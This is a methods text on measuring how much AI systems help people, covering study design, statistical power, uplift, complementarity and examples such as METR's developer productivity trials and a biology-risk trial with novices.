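A full study of joint performance compares the human alone, the AI alone and the team. The result depends on which tools the "human alone" group can use, since the same system could show a large uplift over people with no tools and none over people with a chatbot. If participants get no tools, the study measures what the AI adds to their own knowledge. If they keep their usual tools, it measures what the AI adds to current practice, which is normally what a buyer wants to know. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, for instance, the control group could search the web as they would at home. If participants' usual tools already include a chatbot, the study measures whether the new system is better than the old one.

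*Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI* (2025) compared people using PowerGPT, an AI tool for planning the statistics of a trial, with people using textbooks, statistical software and search engines but no AI. An ordinary chatbot might have helped just as much, so this comparison can't show whether any difference came from PowerGPT specifically or from AI assistance in general, although the paper claims it can. Separating the two would take a third group using an ordinary chatbot.

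Keeping AI away from a control group is also becoming hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now include AI, that participants may use a chatbot after hours, and that people who know each other may share what they learn. These problems make the groups more alike, so a real uplift looks smaller. Researchers can look for signs of them in browser logs, sudden overnight improvements and answers worded like a model's.

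#### Between-subjects and within-subjects designs

In a between-subjects design, each person works in one condition. In a within-subjects design, each person works in both, on different tasks, so stable differences in ability between people cancel out. METR used a within-subjects design in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Developers chose real work from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI.

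When participants work in both conditions, they get better with practice, they get tired, and what they do in one condition can carry over into the other. Having half of them start with the AI and half without spreads practice and fatigue evenly between the conditions, but it can't remove a carry-over that happens in only one direction. If the AI teaches people a technique on the first task, they will do better alone on the second, and the uplift will look too small. A good check is to compare the conditions on everyone's first task, before anything has carried over.

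*CentaurEval* balanced the order of its tasks and put 24 hours between two sessions. It checked for order effects by asking participants whether earlier tasks had influenced them, and they mostly said no. Their scores on the first task would have been better evidence. A within-subjects design suits short, separate tasks from which people learn little. If the AI is likely to teach them something, a between-subjects design is safer.

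### Sample size

Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose that people answer 45% of questions correctly without an AI and 55% with one, and that the researcher wants 80% power with the usual 5% threshold for significance. The number of independent answers needed in each arm (group) is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.45)² ≈ 390.

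The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the difference to 5 points would roughly quadruple the required sample size.

Ten answers from one person are not independent, since a strong participant tends to get most of them right. The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in answers comes from differences between people. With m tasks per person and an intraclass correlation of r, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. For ten tasks and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each arm needs about 740 answers, or 74 people. A researcher who ignored this correlation would recruit 39 people per arm and have about a 53% chance of detecting the effect.

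Each task added to a session reduces the required number of participants by less. With 20 tasks each, the study still needs 57 people per arm, and no number of tasks could bring it below 39. A within-subjects design reduces the number further. If everyone did five tasks with the AI and five without, the study would need about 70 people in total instead of 148, provided that the AI helped everyone about equally and working in one condition didn't affect performance in the other.

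For more complicated designs, researchers can simulate the study to choose a sample size. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a statistical model to a pilot with 57 people, generated artificial datasets of 100 to 500 participants, and found that 300 participants would give more than 80% power.

#### Tasks are a sample too

The tasks in a study are a sample of a larger set of similar tasks, and an AI will help with some more than others. Suppose its benefit averages 10 points but varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20. With ten tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives the estimated average a margin of error of about 14 points, however many people take part. The 74 people per arm could then establish that the AI helps on those ten tasks, but not that it helps on similar tasks in general. With 40 tasks, the margin falls to about 6 points, and each participant can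 do a random ten of them.

Researchers often overlook how the number of tasks, items or raters limits a study's power. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a test of models editing code, calculated how many repeated runs it needed but treated its set of 36 tasks as fixed. By its own account, more tasks would have raised its power, but more repeats would not. Studies in which people rate a model's output have a similar weakness. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), the most common design at a 2019 conference on language technology used three raters for each of 100 items. Given typical variation, that design had too little power to detect differences below about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) adds that, when the analysis allows for differences between raters, power also depends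 on how many raters there are and how evenly they share the work.

### The scoring rule

*CentaurEval* shows how much a study's conclusions can depend on the scoring rule. The AI alone looks useless when only perfect solutions count. But with its procedural faults fixed, it passed 30.1% of tests, close to the 33.5% passed by people working alone. Either rule can be right, because a program that fails one test may be worthless or may need only a one-line correction. Researchers should choose the rule that matches how people will use the solutions, and choose it before seeing any scores. If two reasonable rules lead to different conclusions, researchers should report the results under both.

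Automatic scoring is consistent and takes little effort, but it misses qualities such as the readability of code. Human graders can judge these, though they should not know which condition produced the work. If graders often disagree, the scoring rule is too vague. The researcher must also decide whether to tell participants the right answer after each task, because feedback can change how well people and AI perform together.

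### Time and token budgets

People do better with more time, and models often do better with more computing. Haupt and Brynjolfsson describe both with a production function, which in economics relates output to capital and labour:

Y = f(K, L)

Performance on the task is Y = f(K, L), where K is the compute or token budget and L is minutes of human time. Each model has its own f. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The human alone scores f(0, L), the AI alone scores f(K, 0), and the team scores f(K, L). The table gives invented scores out of 100 for one model.

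| Token budget | 0 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 45 | 52 |
| 20,000 | 35 | 52 | 62 | 67 |
| 40,000 | 38 | 56 | 65 | 69 |

At 20 minutes and 20,000 tokens, uplift is 62 − 45 = 17 points. At 10 minutes it is 22 points, so an uplift figure means little without its time limit. Going from 20 to 30 minutes with the AI adds 5 points, or about 0.5 points per minute. Doubling the tokens at 20 minutes adds 3 points, about as much as six more minutes of human time. A manager who knows what staff time and tokens cost can work out which to buy more of.

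The table also shows the danger of setting no time limit. People score 52 after 30 minutes alone or after 10 minutes with the AI. If everyone stopped on reaching 52, a study that recorded only scores would find no uplift, even though the AI had saved 20 minutes. Estimating the value of a minute requires assigning time limits at random. People who choose to work longer may be more diligent or struggling, so comparing them with faster workers would not isolate the effect of time.

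A time limit is too tight if most people reach it before finishing. *CentaurEval* allowed 60 minutes and recorded every failure as 60 minutes, so the average time falls whenever more people pass, even if nobody works faster. The average was 53.4 minutes alone and 46.5 with Copilot. These averages imply that solved tasks took about 25 minutes alone and 17 with Copilot, at every level of difficulty. Hard tasks should take longer than easy ones, so these times need checking against the raw data before anyone relies on them.

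Conditions can also differ in how much computing they use. *CentaurEval*'s teams used about 2.2 million tokens per task, compared with 0.5 million for the AI alone. The extra computing probably doesn't explain the teams' advantage, because the AI alone passed only 3.1% of tasks even with ten attempts.

### Incentives

Flat pay is simple, but it rewards participants for finishing quickly. A bonus for each correct answer gives them a reason to check what the AI tells them. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) paid crowd workers £2.50 plus £0.10 for each correct decision out of 16, so that wrongly relying on the AI would cost them part of the bonus. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) paid £3.80 plus £0.05 for each correct decision out of 20.

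Even though they offered bonuses, the two teams excluded 65 of 314 participants in the first study and 90 of 324 in the second for failing an attention check. Both had recruited extra people to allow for this. Exclusions can still bias the comparison if one condition is duller and more of its participants stop paying attention, so researchers should report the number of exclusions in each group. Weak incentives also lead some participants to answer very quickly or accept everything the AI suggests. Large bonuses, however, can tempt the control group to use a forbidden chatbot.

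### Pre-registration

Pre-registering a study means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. The plan states the main outcome, the sample size, the rules for excluding participants and the analysis. Without a plan, researchers can try several outcomes and report only the one that worked. With ten unrelated outcomes and no real effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. A result is suspect if the reported main outcome differs from the one in the plan, or if the result depends on an unusual exclusion.

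*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. In the worked example, this would raise the number of people per arm from 74 to about 125. The researchers who ran the pilot study in a biological laboratory argue instead that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for studies of uplift, which should describe how an AI changes people's behaviour.

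A pilot should aim to describe what happens, since it may have a dozen participants and a protocol that is still changing. But a hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know how large the benefit is and how uncertain the estimate is. Researchers can provide both by pre-registering one main outcome and labelling all findings from the transcripts as exploratory. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI evaluations, also asks researchers to state the smallest effect they could have detected, so that readers don't take a small study's null result as proof of no effect.

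The plan can include the final claim with its numbers left blank. *Principles and Guidelines* provides a template for this claim, covering the population and task, the kind of AI access, the effect with its confidence interval, the comparison and the period of the study.

### Consent

Participants need to know what they will do, what the researchers will record and that they may stop. Researchers should be especially careful about what they record, because people tell chatbots private things. *CentaurEval* had approval from an ethics board, obtained written consent and gave participants anonymous accounts. Under its consent form, participants could withdraw without penalty, but would receive the $40 payment only if they completed all four tasks and the questionnaires. Paying people for the time they have spent, even if they withdraw, avoids this pressure to continue.

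Researchers also have to decide how much to tell participants about the study's purpose. Participants who know that it is about the benefits of AI may try harder when they have it, and unlike patients in a drug trial, they can't be given a placebo. Researchers can truthfully say that the study compares ways of working, and explain the hypothesis afterwards. People in the control group who had hoped to use the AI may be more likely to drop out, so a difference in dropout rates between groups is a warning sign.

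### Objections to human studies

Cost is the most common objection to these studies. According to METR, the biology trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading biology benchmark and $2.9 million for another. This comparison somewhat favors the trial, because developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model for little money. In its essay, METR responds that most benchmarks soon become too easy for new models, and that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding a model is easy. Each added group still needs enough participants of its own. Smaller studies can cost far less. *CentaurEval* spent about $2,280 on participants and software subscriptions, not counting the researchers' time.

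The objection that these studies are slow is harder to answer. The biology trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and AI companies launched four new frontier models during that time. METR's essay proposes running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use on every model in between. This works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published a model for anyone to download. Some results also stay useful for later studies, such as the trial's baseline for how well novices do without AI.

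Differences between people make results noisy, but they are also part of what the study should measure. If a system helps experts and misleads beginners, a measure that removed these differences would hide the main finding. Random assignment, within-subjects designs and larger samples keep the noise manageable. Kulveit and colleagues single out people's skill at working with AI as a confounding factor, and suggest first finding a way to measure it.

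Critics fairly complain that these studies are hard to reproduce. A company may withdraw the model, and then nobody can repeat the study exactly. Saving the prompts, transcripts, tasks and model version at least allows others to repeat the analysis. *Principles and Guidelines* cites research on the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion but only 34% came close to the original numbers. Replications with new data typically found effects less than half as large. Researchers who use a published effect to choose their sample size should therefore assume that the true effect is smaller.

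Others object that this is just human–computer interaction, a field that has tested software on users for decades. They are largely right about study design, and AI developers should borrow the field's methods or hire its researchers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that its established measures of trust and mental effort depend on questionnaires, trained observers or people thinking aloud, which would be impractical for a public leaderboard with hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries. Measures taken from interaction logs would scale, but they are proxies and need checking first. Until then, a team comparing two or three systems can use the established methods.

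## Measuring helpfulness as a change in what people achieve

Studies with human participants can measure an AI system's helpfulness as uplift, which is the average result for people who had the system minus the average for people who did not, on an outcome that users care about. To estimate uplift, a researcher has to make the two groups comparable and choose the outcome. A poor decision on either can make a useful system look harmful or a useless one look good.

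### Estimating uplift

A person can't do the same task for the first time both with and without AI, but a study can compare two groups and randomly assign one of them to have the AI. Any differences between the groups in skill, motivation and other factors that affect the result are then due to chance. If people choose for themselves, the most motivated or skilled may pick the AI, and the effect of their motivation or skill will look like an effect of the AI.

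Some people who receive a system will ignore it. If a study compares those who used it with those who didn't, the groups being compared are no longer randomly assigned. Suppose that 1,000 doctors are randomly assigned an assistant, another 1,000 aren't, and each doctor diagnoses one case. Without help, 60% of each group would be right. Half of the doctors with the assistant use it, mostly the less confident ones, and it raises their accuracy from 50% to 60%. The other half ignore it and are right 70% of the time. Comparing these two halves makes the assistant appear to lower accuracy by 10 percentage points. Comparing all the doctors by assigned group shows that it raises accuracy by 5 points, from 60% to 65%.

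Statisticians call this comparison by assigned group "intention to treat". It measures the effect of offering the system, and an employer or hospital usually has to decide whether to offer it. If the offer makes no difference to people who ignore the system, dividing the uplift by the share who used it gives the effect on users. In the example, that is 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 points.

The researcher then needs an interval around the difference. If p₁ and p₀ are the shares of correct answers with and without the system, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

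(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀).

For the doctors, this gives an interval of about 1 to 9 points for the uplift. With 100 doctors in each group instead of 1,000, the interval would run from −8 to 18, so a 5-point uplift would leave it unclear whether the assistant helps. If each person does several tasks, the formula makes the interval too narrow, because answers from one person resemble each other.

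### Choosing the outcome

| Outcome | How to measure it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time to finish tasks chosen in advance | Worse work, or time saved on tasks that hardly matter |
| Quality | Grading by people who don't know who had AI | Extra time spent on reaching that quality |
| Completed work | Cases closed, changes accepted, products released | Units of work that are smaller or less useful than before |
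| Learning | A test without the tool, after people have used it | Benefits to people who will always have the tool |
| Later welfare | Health, income or safety months afterwards | Small effects among many other causes |

An AI can speed up one step without producing more finished work, and more finished work may not leave anyone better off. People's later welfare is much closer than speed to what most users ultimately want, but measuring it takes longer and requires more participants. Suppose an assistant raises the share of correct diagnoses by 10 percentage points, and one in five of the additional correct diagnoses improves the patient's health. The share of patients whose health improves then rises by only 2 points, and detecting an effect five times smaller takes roughly 25 times as many patients.

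A sensible compromise is to choose as the main outcome the one closest to the user's goal that the study can measure precisely, and to record earlier steps too. For example, the medical-advice trial by Bean and colleagues scored people's decisions and also checked what the models had told them.

### Developers who felt faster but were slower

Asking people how much an AI helped them is far cheaper than measuring it, but a trial by METR shows how wrong the answers can be. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. Chance decided whether they could use AI on each task. METR estimated

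S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1,

so a negative S means that AI saved time. The developers forecast an S of −24%. After the study, they believed it had been −20%. The measured value was +19%, meaning that tasks took longer when they could use AI.

A follow-up by METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as +2% to +39%. The true slowdown could therefore be very small, but the 20% saving the developers believed in is far outside the interval. The trial is better evidence that they misjudged the effect than of the effect's size.

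These developers were reasonably good at judging how long a task would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. Judging the effect of AI is harder, because a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. Experts who read a description of the trial did no better, with economists predicting that AI would cut completion time by 39% and machine learning researchers predicting 38%.

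The analysis also illustrates intention to treat, because METR counted tasks as AI-allowed even when developers chose not to use AI on them. Developers made that choice in 16.4% of METR's labelled screen recordings of AI-allowed tasks. Dropping those tasks would have removed the ones on which developers expected AI to be useless.

By chance, the AI-allowed tasks were slightly harder, and the raw averages show a slowdown of 34%. METR arrived at 19% by adjusting for difficulty, using forecasts that developers had made before the random assignment. This adjustment is safe because AI could not have influenced the forecasts. Adjusting for something measured afterwards, such as the length of the finished code, could remove part of the effect of AI.

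Lines of code would also have been a misleading outcome measure. Developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour of work when they could use AI, so counting lines would have shown a large gain even though tasks took longer.

In another randomised trial, 96 Google engineers were given the same complex task, and those with AI features took about 21% less time, though the confidence interval was wide (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024, *How much does AI impact development speed?*). This result is compatible with METR's because METR's developers knew their own large, mature projects extremely well, and the slowdown was greater on the issues they knew best. An engineer given an assigned task has less of that knowledge, so AI can help more.

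### Why the follow-up trial was hard to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. It again chose at random which tasks allowed AI. With AI allowed, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval −38% to +9%), and the new ones took 4% less (interval −15% to +9%). Both estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include a possible slowdown.

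METR considers these estimates unreliable because developers chose whether to take part and which tasks to submit. More developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and random assignment could not correct for this because it only balances the tasks that are submitted.

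METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the inconvenience. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, and couldn't say how long either had taken. METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger than its estimates, which is likely given which tasks were missing, but the trial can't show how much larger. The change from +19% to −18% among the returning developers can't be used to measure progress in AI either, because their pay and choice of tasks changed along with the tools.

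METR is considering several new designs:

- Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay could persuade more developers to follow the rules.
- Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop them from holding back particular ones, but would make the work less realistic.
- Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing would also stop selective submission. However, more people might refuse to take part, and the trial would have less power.

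A company introducing a tool can also randomly choose which employees receive it first and compare the groups until everyone has it. Nobody has to give up a tool they already have, although employees may still use a similar one at home.

### Faster work and more valuable work

An accurate measure of time saved can still overstate how much an AI helps, because people change what they work on when some tasks take less time. Suppose a researcher spends 22 hours a week on experiments. With AI, she spends 20 hours on experiments and 2 on an interactive dashboard that would have taken 20 hours without it. Her week's work would have taken 40 hours without AI, so measured by time saved, she works 1.8 times as fast. But if the dashboard is only worth as much to her project as three hours of experiments, the value of her week has risen from 22 to 23 hours of experiments, or about 5%.

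METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how much AI changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3 times as fast, while three questions about value gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. The gap is consistent with people using AI for many tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

These figures are estimates rather than measured uplifts, because respondents had to imagine a month without AI. Developers in METR's earlier trial got this kind of comparison wrong. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps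 because they knew about the earlier trial.

Unlike a trial with fixed tasks, a survey can still show which tasks people have taken on because of AI. METR suggests surveying managers or productivity researchers, rather than workers, to find out how much value AI adds. Managers can better see what the organisation gained, though they too are guessing at what would have happened without AI.

### From code written to software released

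Companies often count completed work. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it adds the change to the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

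Developers in this study chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, rather than being assigned at random, and the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. He and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares each developer's change after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if an adopter goes from 20 to 32 pull requests a month while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, the adopter's output has grown by a factor of 1.6 and theirs by a factor of 1.2. The estimate is then that AI multiplied the adopter's output by 1.6 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.33.

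He and colleagues' main estimate is 1.46 times, down from 2.09 before they removed changes that affected the whole company. It depends on the assumption that, without AI, adopters would have followed the same trend as their coworkers. The two groups' similar trends before adoption support this assumption, but it would still fail if developers reorganised their work in the month they started using AI.

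The size of the effect is uncertain for another reason. Starting to use AI accounts for a rise of about 12%, and the rest of the estimated 46% comes from a tendency for output to grow as developers use AI more. Part of that tendency may run the other way, because productive developers produce more of everything, including AI-written code. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI give average increases of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that builds up over time. This is plausible, but the evidence for some increase is clearly better than the evidence for one as large as 46%.

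The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so there is little sign that developers met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The larger changes came with less human review.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
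| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%, though He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat. Even a steady merge rate would have been weak evidence of quality, because reviewing had become more automated. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but doesn't rule out slower damage, such as code that is harder to maintain. The company also spent more than ten times as much per pull request on its main AI tool in April 2026 as in July 2025.

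The study found no way to measure how much the extra code accomplished. Counting software releases comes closer, because customers can use a release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) report that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. Each release may have contained more, or the additional code may have waited for people to review and test it. Some of it may also have been of little use. A company that measured only coding activity could not distinguish these possibilities and would probably expect far more new software than it got.

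### Satisfaction and success

Satisfaction is a poor substitute for success as a measure of helpfulness, though it is worth measuring for its own sake because people may reasonably prefer a pleasant tool. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked 470 people to find an embassy on a map of an imaginary city. Participants were randomly assigned to get directions from a friendly chatbot, a curt chatbot or written instructions. Both chatbots used the same model and had the same route information.

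People with the friendly chatbot rated the conversation about six points higher on a scale from 19 to 133. They also found the embassy 76% of the time, compared with 62% for people with the curt chatbot (the confidence interval for the difference was 4 to 24 percentage points). Friendliness seems to have helped, although the chatbots differed in more than tone. The friendly one had instructions to repeat directions patiently if the user got confused, and the curt one had instructions not to suggest follow-up questions.

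The people with written instructions did best. If only the two chatbots had been compared, the friendly one would have seemed the right product to build, even though a page of text would have served users better. However, the comparison between text and chatbots somewhat favoured the text, because the instructions included details that the chatbots gave only when asked, such as that the right castle had four towers and that the embassy was opposite the post office. This may explain part of the difference. The task was also simple, and the map was always in view. A chatbot might be more useful in an unfamiliar city without a map.

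Within the chatbot groups, people who found the embassy were not significantly more satisfied than those who picked the wrong building. Participants received no feedback on their answers, so many who failed presumably thought they had succeeded. Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied than others but less likely to find the embassy. When Derner and colleagues asked whether the chatbot had effectively helped them solve the task, the two groups gave nearly identical average ratings, 6.16 and 5.98 out of 7, despite the 14-point difference in success.

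### Skill that remains without the tool

An assistant can improve people's work while they have it but leave them less capable without it. To measure this, researchers randomly assign people to practise with or without AI, then test everyone without it and compare the results by assigned group. The test needs new questions, because someone who remembers an AI's answer to an old question has not necessarily learned the method.

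Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran such an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had a version designed to give hints instead of solutions, and a control group had no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving one by 127%. In an exam without AI, however, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group. Those who had used the hint-giving one did about as well as the control group.

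Both chatbots greatly improved practice scores, but one lowered exam scores and the other made little difference to them. The exam is the better measure for a school, which aims to teach mathematics. An accountant who will always have the tool may care more about assisted performance, if she keeps enough skill to notice its mistakes. A study for her employer could test that skill by including cases where the AI is wrong or unavailable.

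One test shortly after practice can't show whether a difference lasts. A second test weeks or months later would help, but some participants will have used AI in the meantime. Researchers should ask participants about this use and still analyse everyone in the group they were originally assigned to. Reluctance to work without AI, which METR encountered in its second trial, is not evidence of lost skill, because someone can dislike doing a task the slow way and still do it well.

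### Measuring uplift in harmful abilities

The same method can estimate how much an AI helps someone cause harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call this "harmful capability uplift", the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They argue that current safety tests don't measure it. Benchmarks score a model's answers, and red teams, who probe a model for dangerous output, usually stop once they get some. Neither shows whether a user could act on the answer or could have found the same information with a search engine.

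The control group should have web search and other ordinary resources. Vaccaro and colleagues also want to test the AI alone, to check whether people do more than pass on its output. Because it would be unethical to ask participants to build a weapon, they propose harmless tasks that require similar skills. Researchers would first have to show that performance on these tasks predicts performance on other, similar ones. The suggested minimum is that the prediction explains more than 25% of the variation in new data. This is a low threshold for a decision about catastrophic risk, because nearly three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained.

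Their main measure is a ratio, not a difference:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI.

A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and 5 means that people do five times as well. The ratio highlights increases in rare successes. A rise from 1% to 5% is only 4 percentage points, but it means five times as many people can do the task. A rise from 10% to 50% has the same ratio, so a report should also give both success rates.

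If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the AI has given people an ability they didn't have before. In a small study, though, an infinite ratio may be due to luck. When none of 50 people succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, so a single success in the AI group would be very weak evidence of a new ability.

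In safety studies, missing a dangerous system is worse than raising a false alarm, so Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that these studies have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would cause concern, instead of the usual 80%. They also warn that heavy statistical corrections for testing many outcomes can hide real risks, and ask researchers to report results with and without the corrections.

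### What a null result excludes

The biology trial with 153 novices, from which METR published lessons, is a test of this kind. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) report that 5.2% of novices with language models completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

These percentages match 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76. One more success in the language-model group would have made the groups almost equal. A 95% confidence interval from these counts runs from about −10 to +7 points. As a ratio, U is 0.8, with a rough interval from 0.2 to 2.8.

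The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of an effect large enough to worry about, but it can't rule out a doubling, from 6.6% to about 13%. It doesn't prove that language models gave novices no help, and the slightly lower success rate doesn't show that the models got in the way.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for this situation. Before the study, researchers use a judgement about risk to set a limit, the smallest effect that would matter. Afterwards, they claim safety only if the data exclude effects that large. This trial would have supported a claim of safety for its participants and tasks with a limit of 5, but not with a limit of 2. Researchers have to set the limit in advance because, once they have seen the results, they can always find one that the data satisfy.

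Ruling out smaller effects takes far more people. With a success rate of 6.6% in the control group, a trial needs about 53 people per group for a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase, but about 530 to detect a doubling. Even a trial of that size would estimate only the average effect on people like its participants. It could miss a large benefit to a few unusually capable or determined users, who may matter most for safety. Its results would also apply only to the models that participants used.

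The low success rate is part of the problem. When more than nine in ten people fail with or without AI, a yes-or-no outcome doesn't show how far they got. Counting the steps each person completed would, and it might let researchers detect a smaller uplift with the same number of people. They would then have to show that progress on the early steps makes people more likely to finish.

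## Computing complementarity

Uplift compares people who have an AI system with people who don't, so it can be large even when the people make the AI's results worse. Detecting that takes a third score, from the AI working alone:

uplift = team − human

complementarity effect = team − max(human, AI)

Here max(human, AI) is the higher of the two solo scores. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 had an uplift of 2 points but a complementarity effect of −16 points.

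The two measures can rank tasks in opposite orders. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment in which people classified images of birds and spotted fake hotel reviews. The interface, participant pool and AI accuracy were the same for both tasks.

| Task | Human | AI | Team | Uplift | Complementarity effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
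| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |

The AI was more useful for the hotel reviews when judged by uplift, but a website that wanted to remove fake reviews would have done better to use the AI alone. The two measures are equal for the birds because people scored higher than the AI, so both formulas subtract the human score.

### The ceiling for a team that picks the right member

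A team has little to gain if its members fail on the same items. Imagine a team that always picks the right member's answer whenever either member is right. It fails only when both are wrong, so its accuracy is

ceiling = 1 − P(both wrong).

If errors are independent, the items that one member gets wrong are no harder than average for the other, and P(both wrong) is the product of the two error rates. The ceiling is then 1 − 0.19 × 0.27 = 94.9% for the birds and 1 − 0.45 × 0.27 = 87.9% for the hotel reviews.

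People and models seldom make independent errors, because some images, such as blurred photographs, are hard for both. Out of 100 bird images, the AI gets 27 wrong and the person gets 19 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 5 images, so a perfect choice between their answers would be right about 95% of the time. If blurred photographs raised the overlap to 12 images, this ceiling would drop to 88%. If the AI were wrong on all 19 images that the person got wrong, the ceiling would be 81%, the same as the person's accuracy alone.

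*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) measured this overlap on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether a model was lying or whether an agent's plan was unsafe. The human answer to each question was the most common answer from three crowd workers. The human answers were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13% of the questions, giving a ceiling of 87.0%. Both were actually wrong on 22%, so the ceiling was 78.0%.

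To calculate a ceiling from data, a researcher needs both members' solo answers to the same items. The ceiling is the AI's accuracy plus the share of items on which the human is right and the AI wrong, which in this study is 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. If only the overall accuracies h and a are available, an assumed correlation φ between the errors gives an estimate:

P(both wrong) = (1 − h)(1 − a) + φ × √(h(1 − h) × a(1 − a)).

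A φ of 0 means that errors are independent, and Shi and colleagues found a φ of 0.41 between people and models. With that value, the ceilings in the example would be 87.7% for the birds and 78.8% for the hotel reviews. The bird team scored 90%, so either its members' errors were less correlated than that or the team sometimes found answers that neither member would have given alone.

The ceiling strictly applies only to choosing between two finished answers, and teams can also produce an answer that neither member gave. For example, the average of two estimates of a house price can be closer to the true price than either estimate. Advice can also lower the ceiling by making people's errors more like the AI's. Crowd workers correctly answered 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, but only 20.6% when they saw three suggested answers from Sonnet. The ceiling for later choosing between the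 assisted human answer and the model's is therefore about 72%.

### The better of two noisy scores

The complementarity formula is biased when the two solo scores are close. Suppose the human alone and the AI alone would each score 70% in the long run, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points (the typical distance between a measured score and the true one). One measured score will be higher by chance, and the formula always uses the higher one, so the score it uses will be above 70% on average.

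The higher of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. Over many repetitions of the study, the two scores average 70% and half the gap averages 3/√π, or about 1.7 points, so the baseline averages about 71.7%. A team whose true score is also 70% will therefore seem to have a complementarity effect of about −1.7 points on average, although combining the humans and the AI did no harm.

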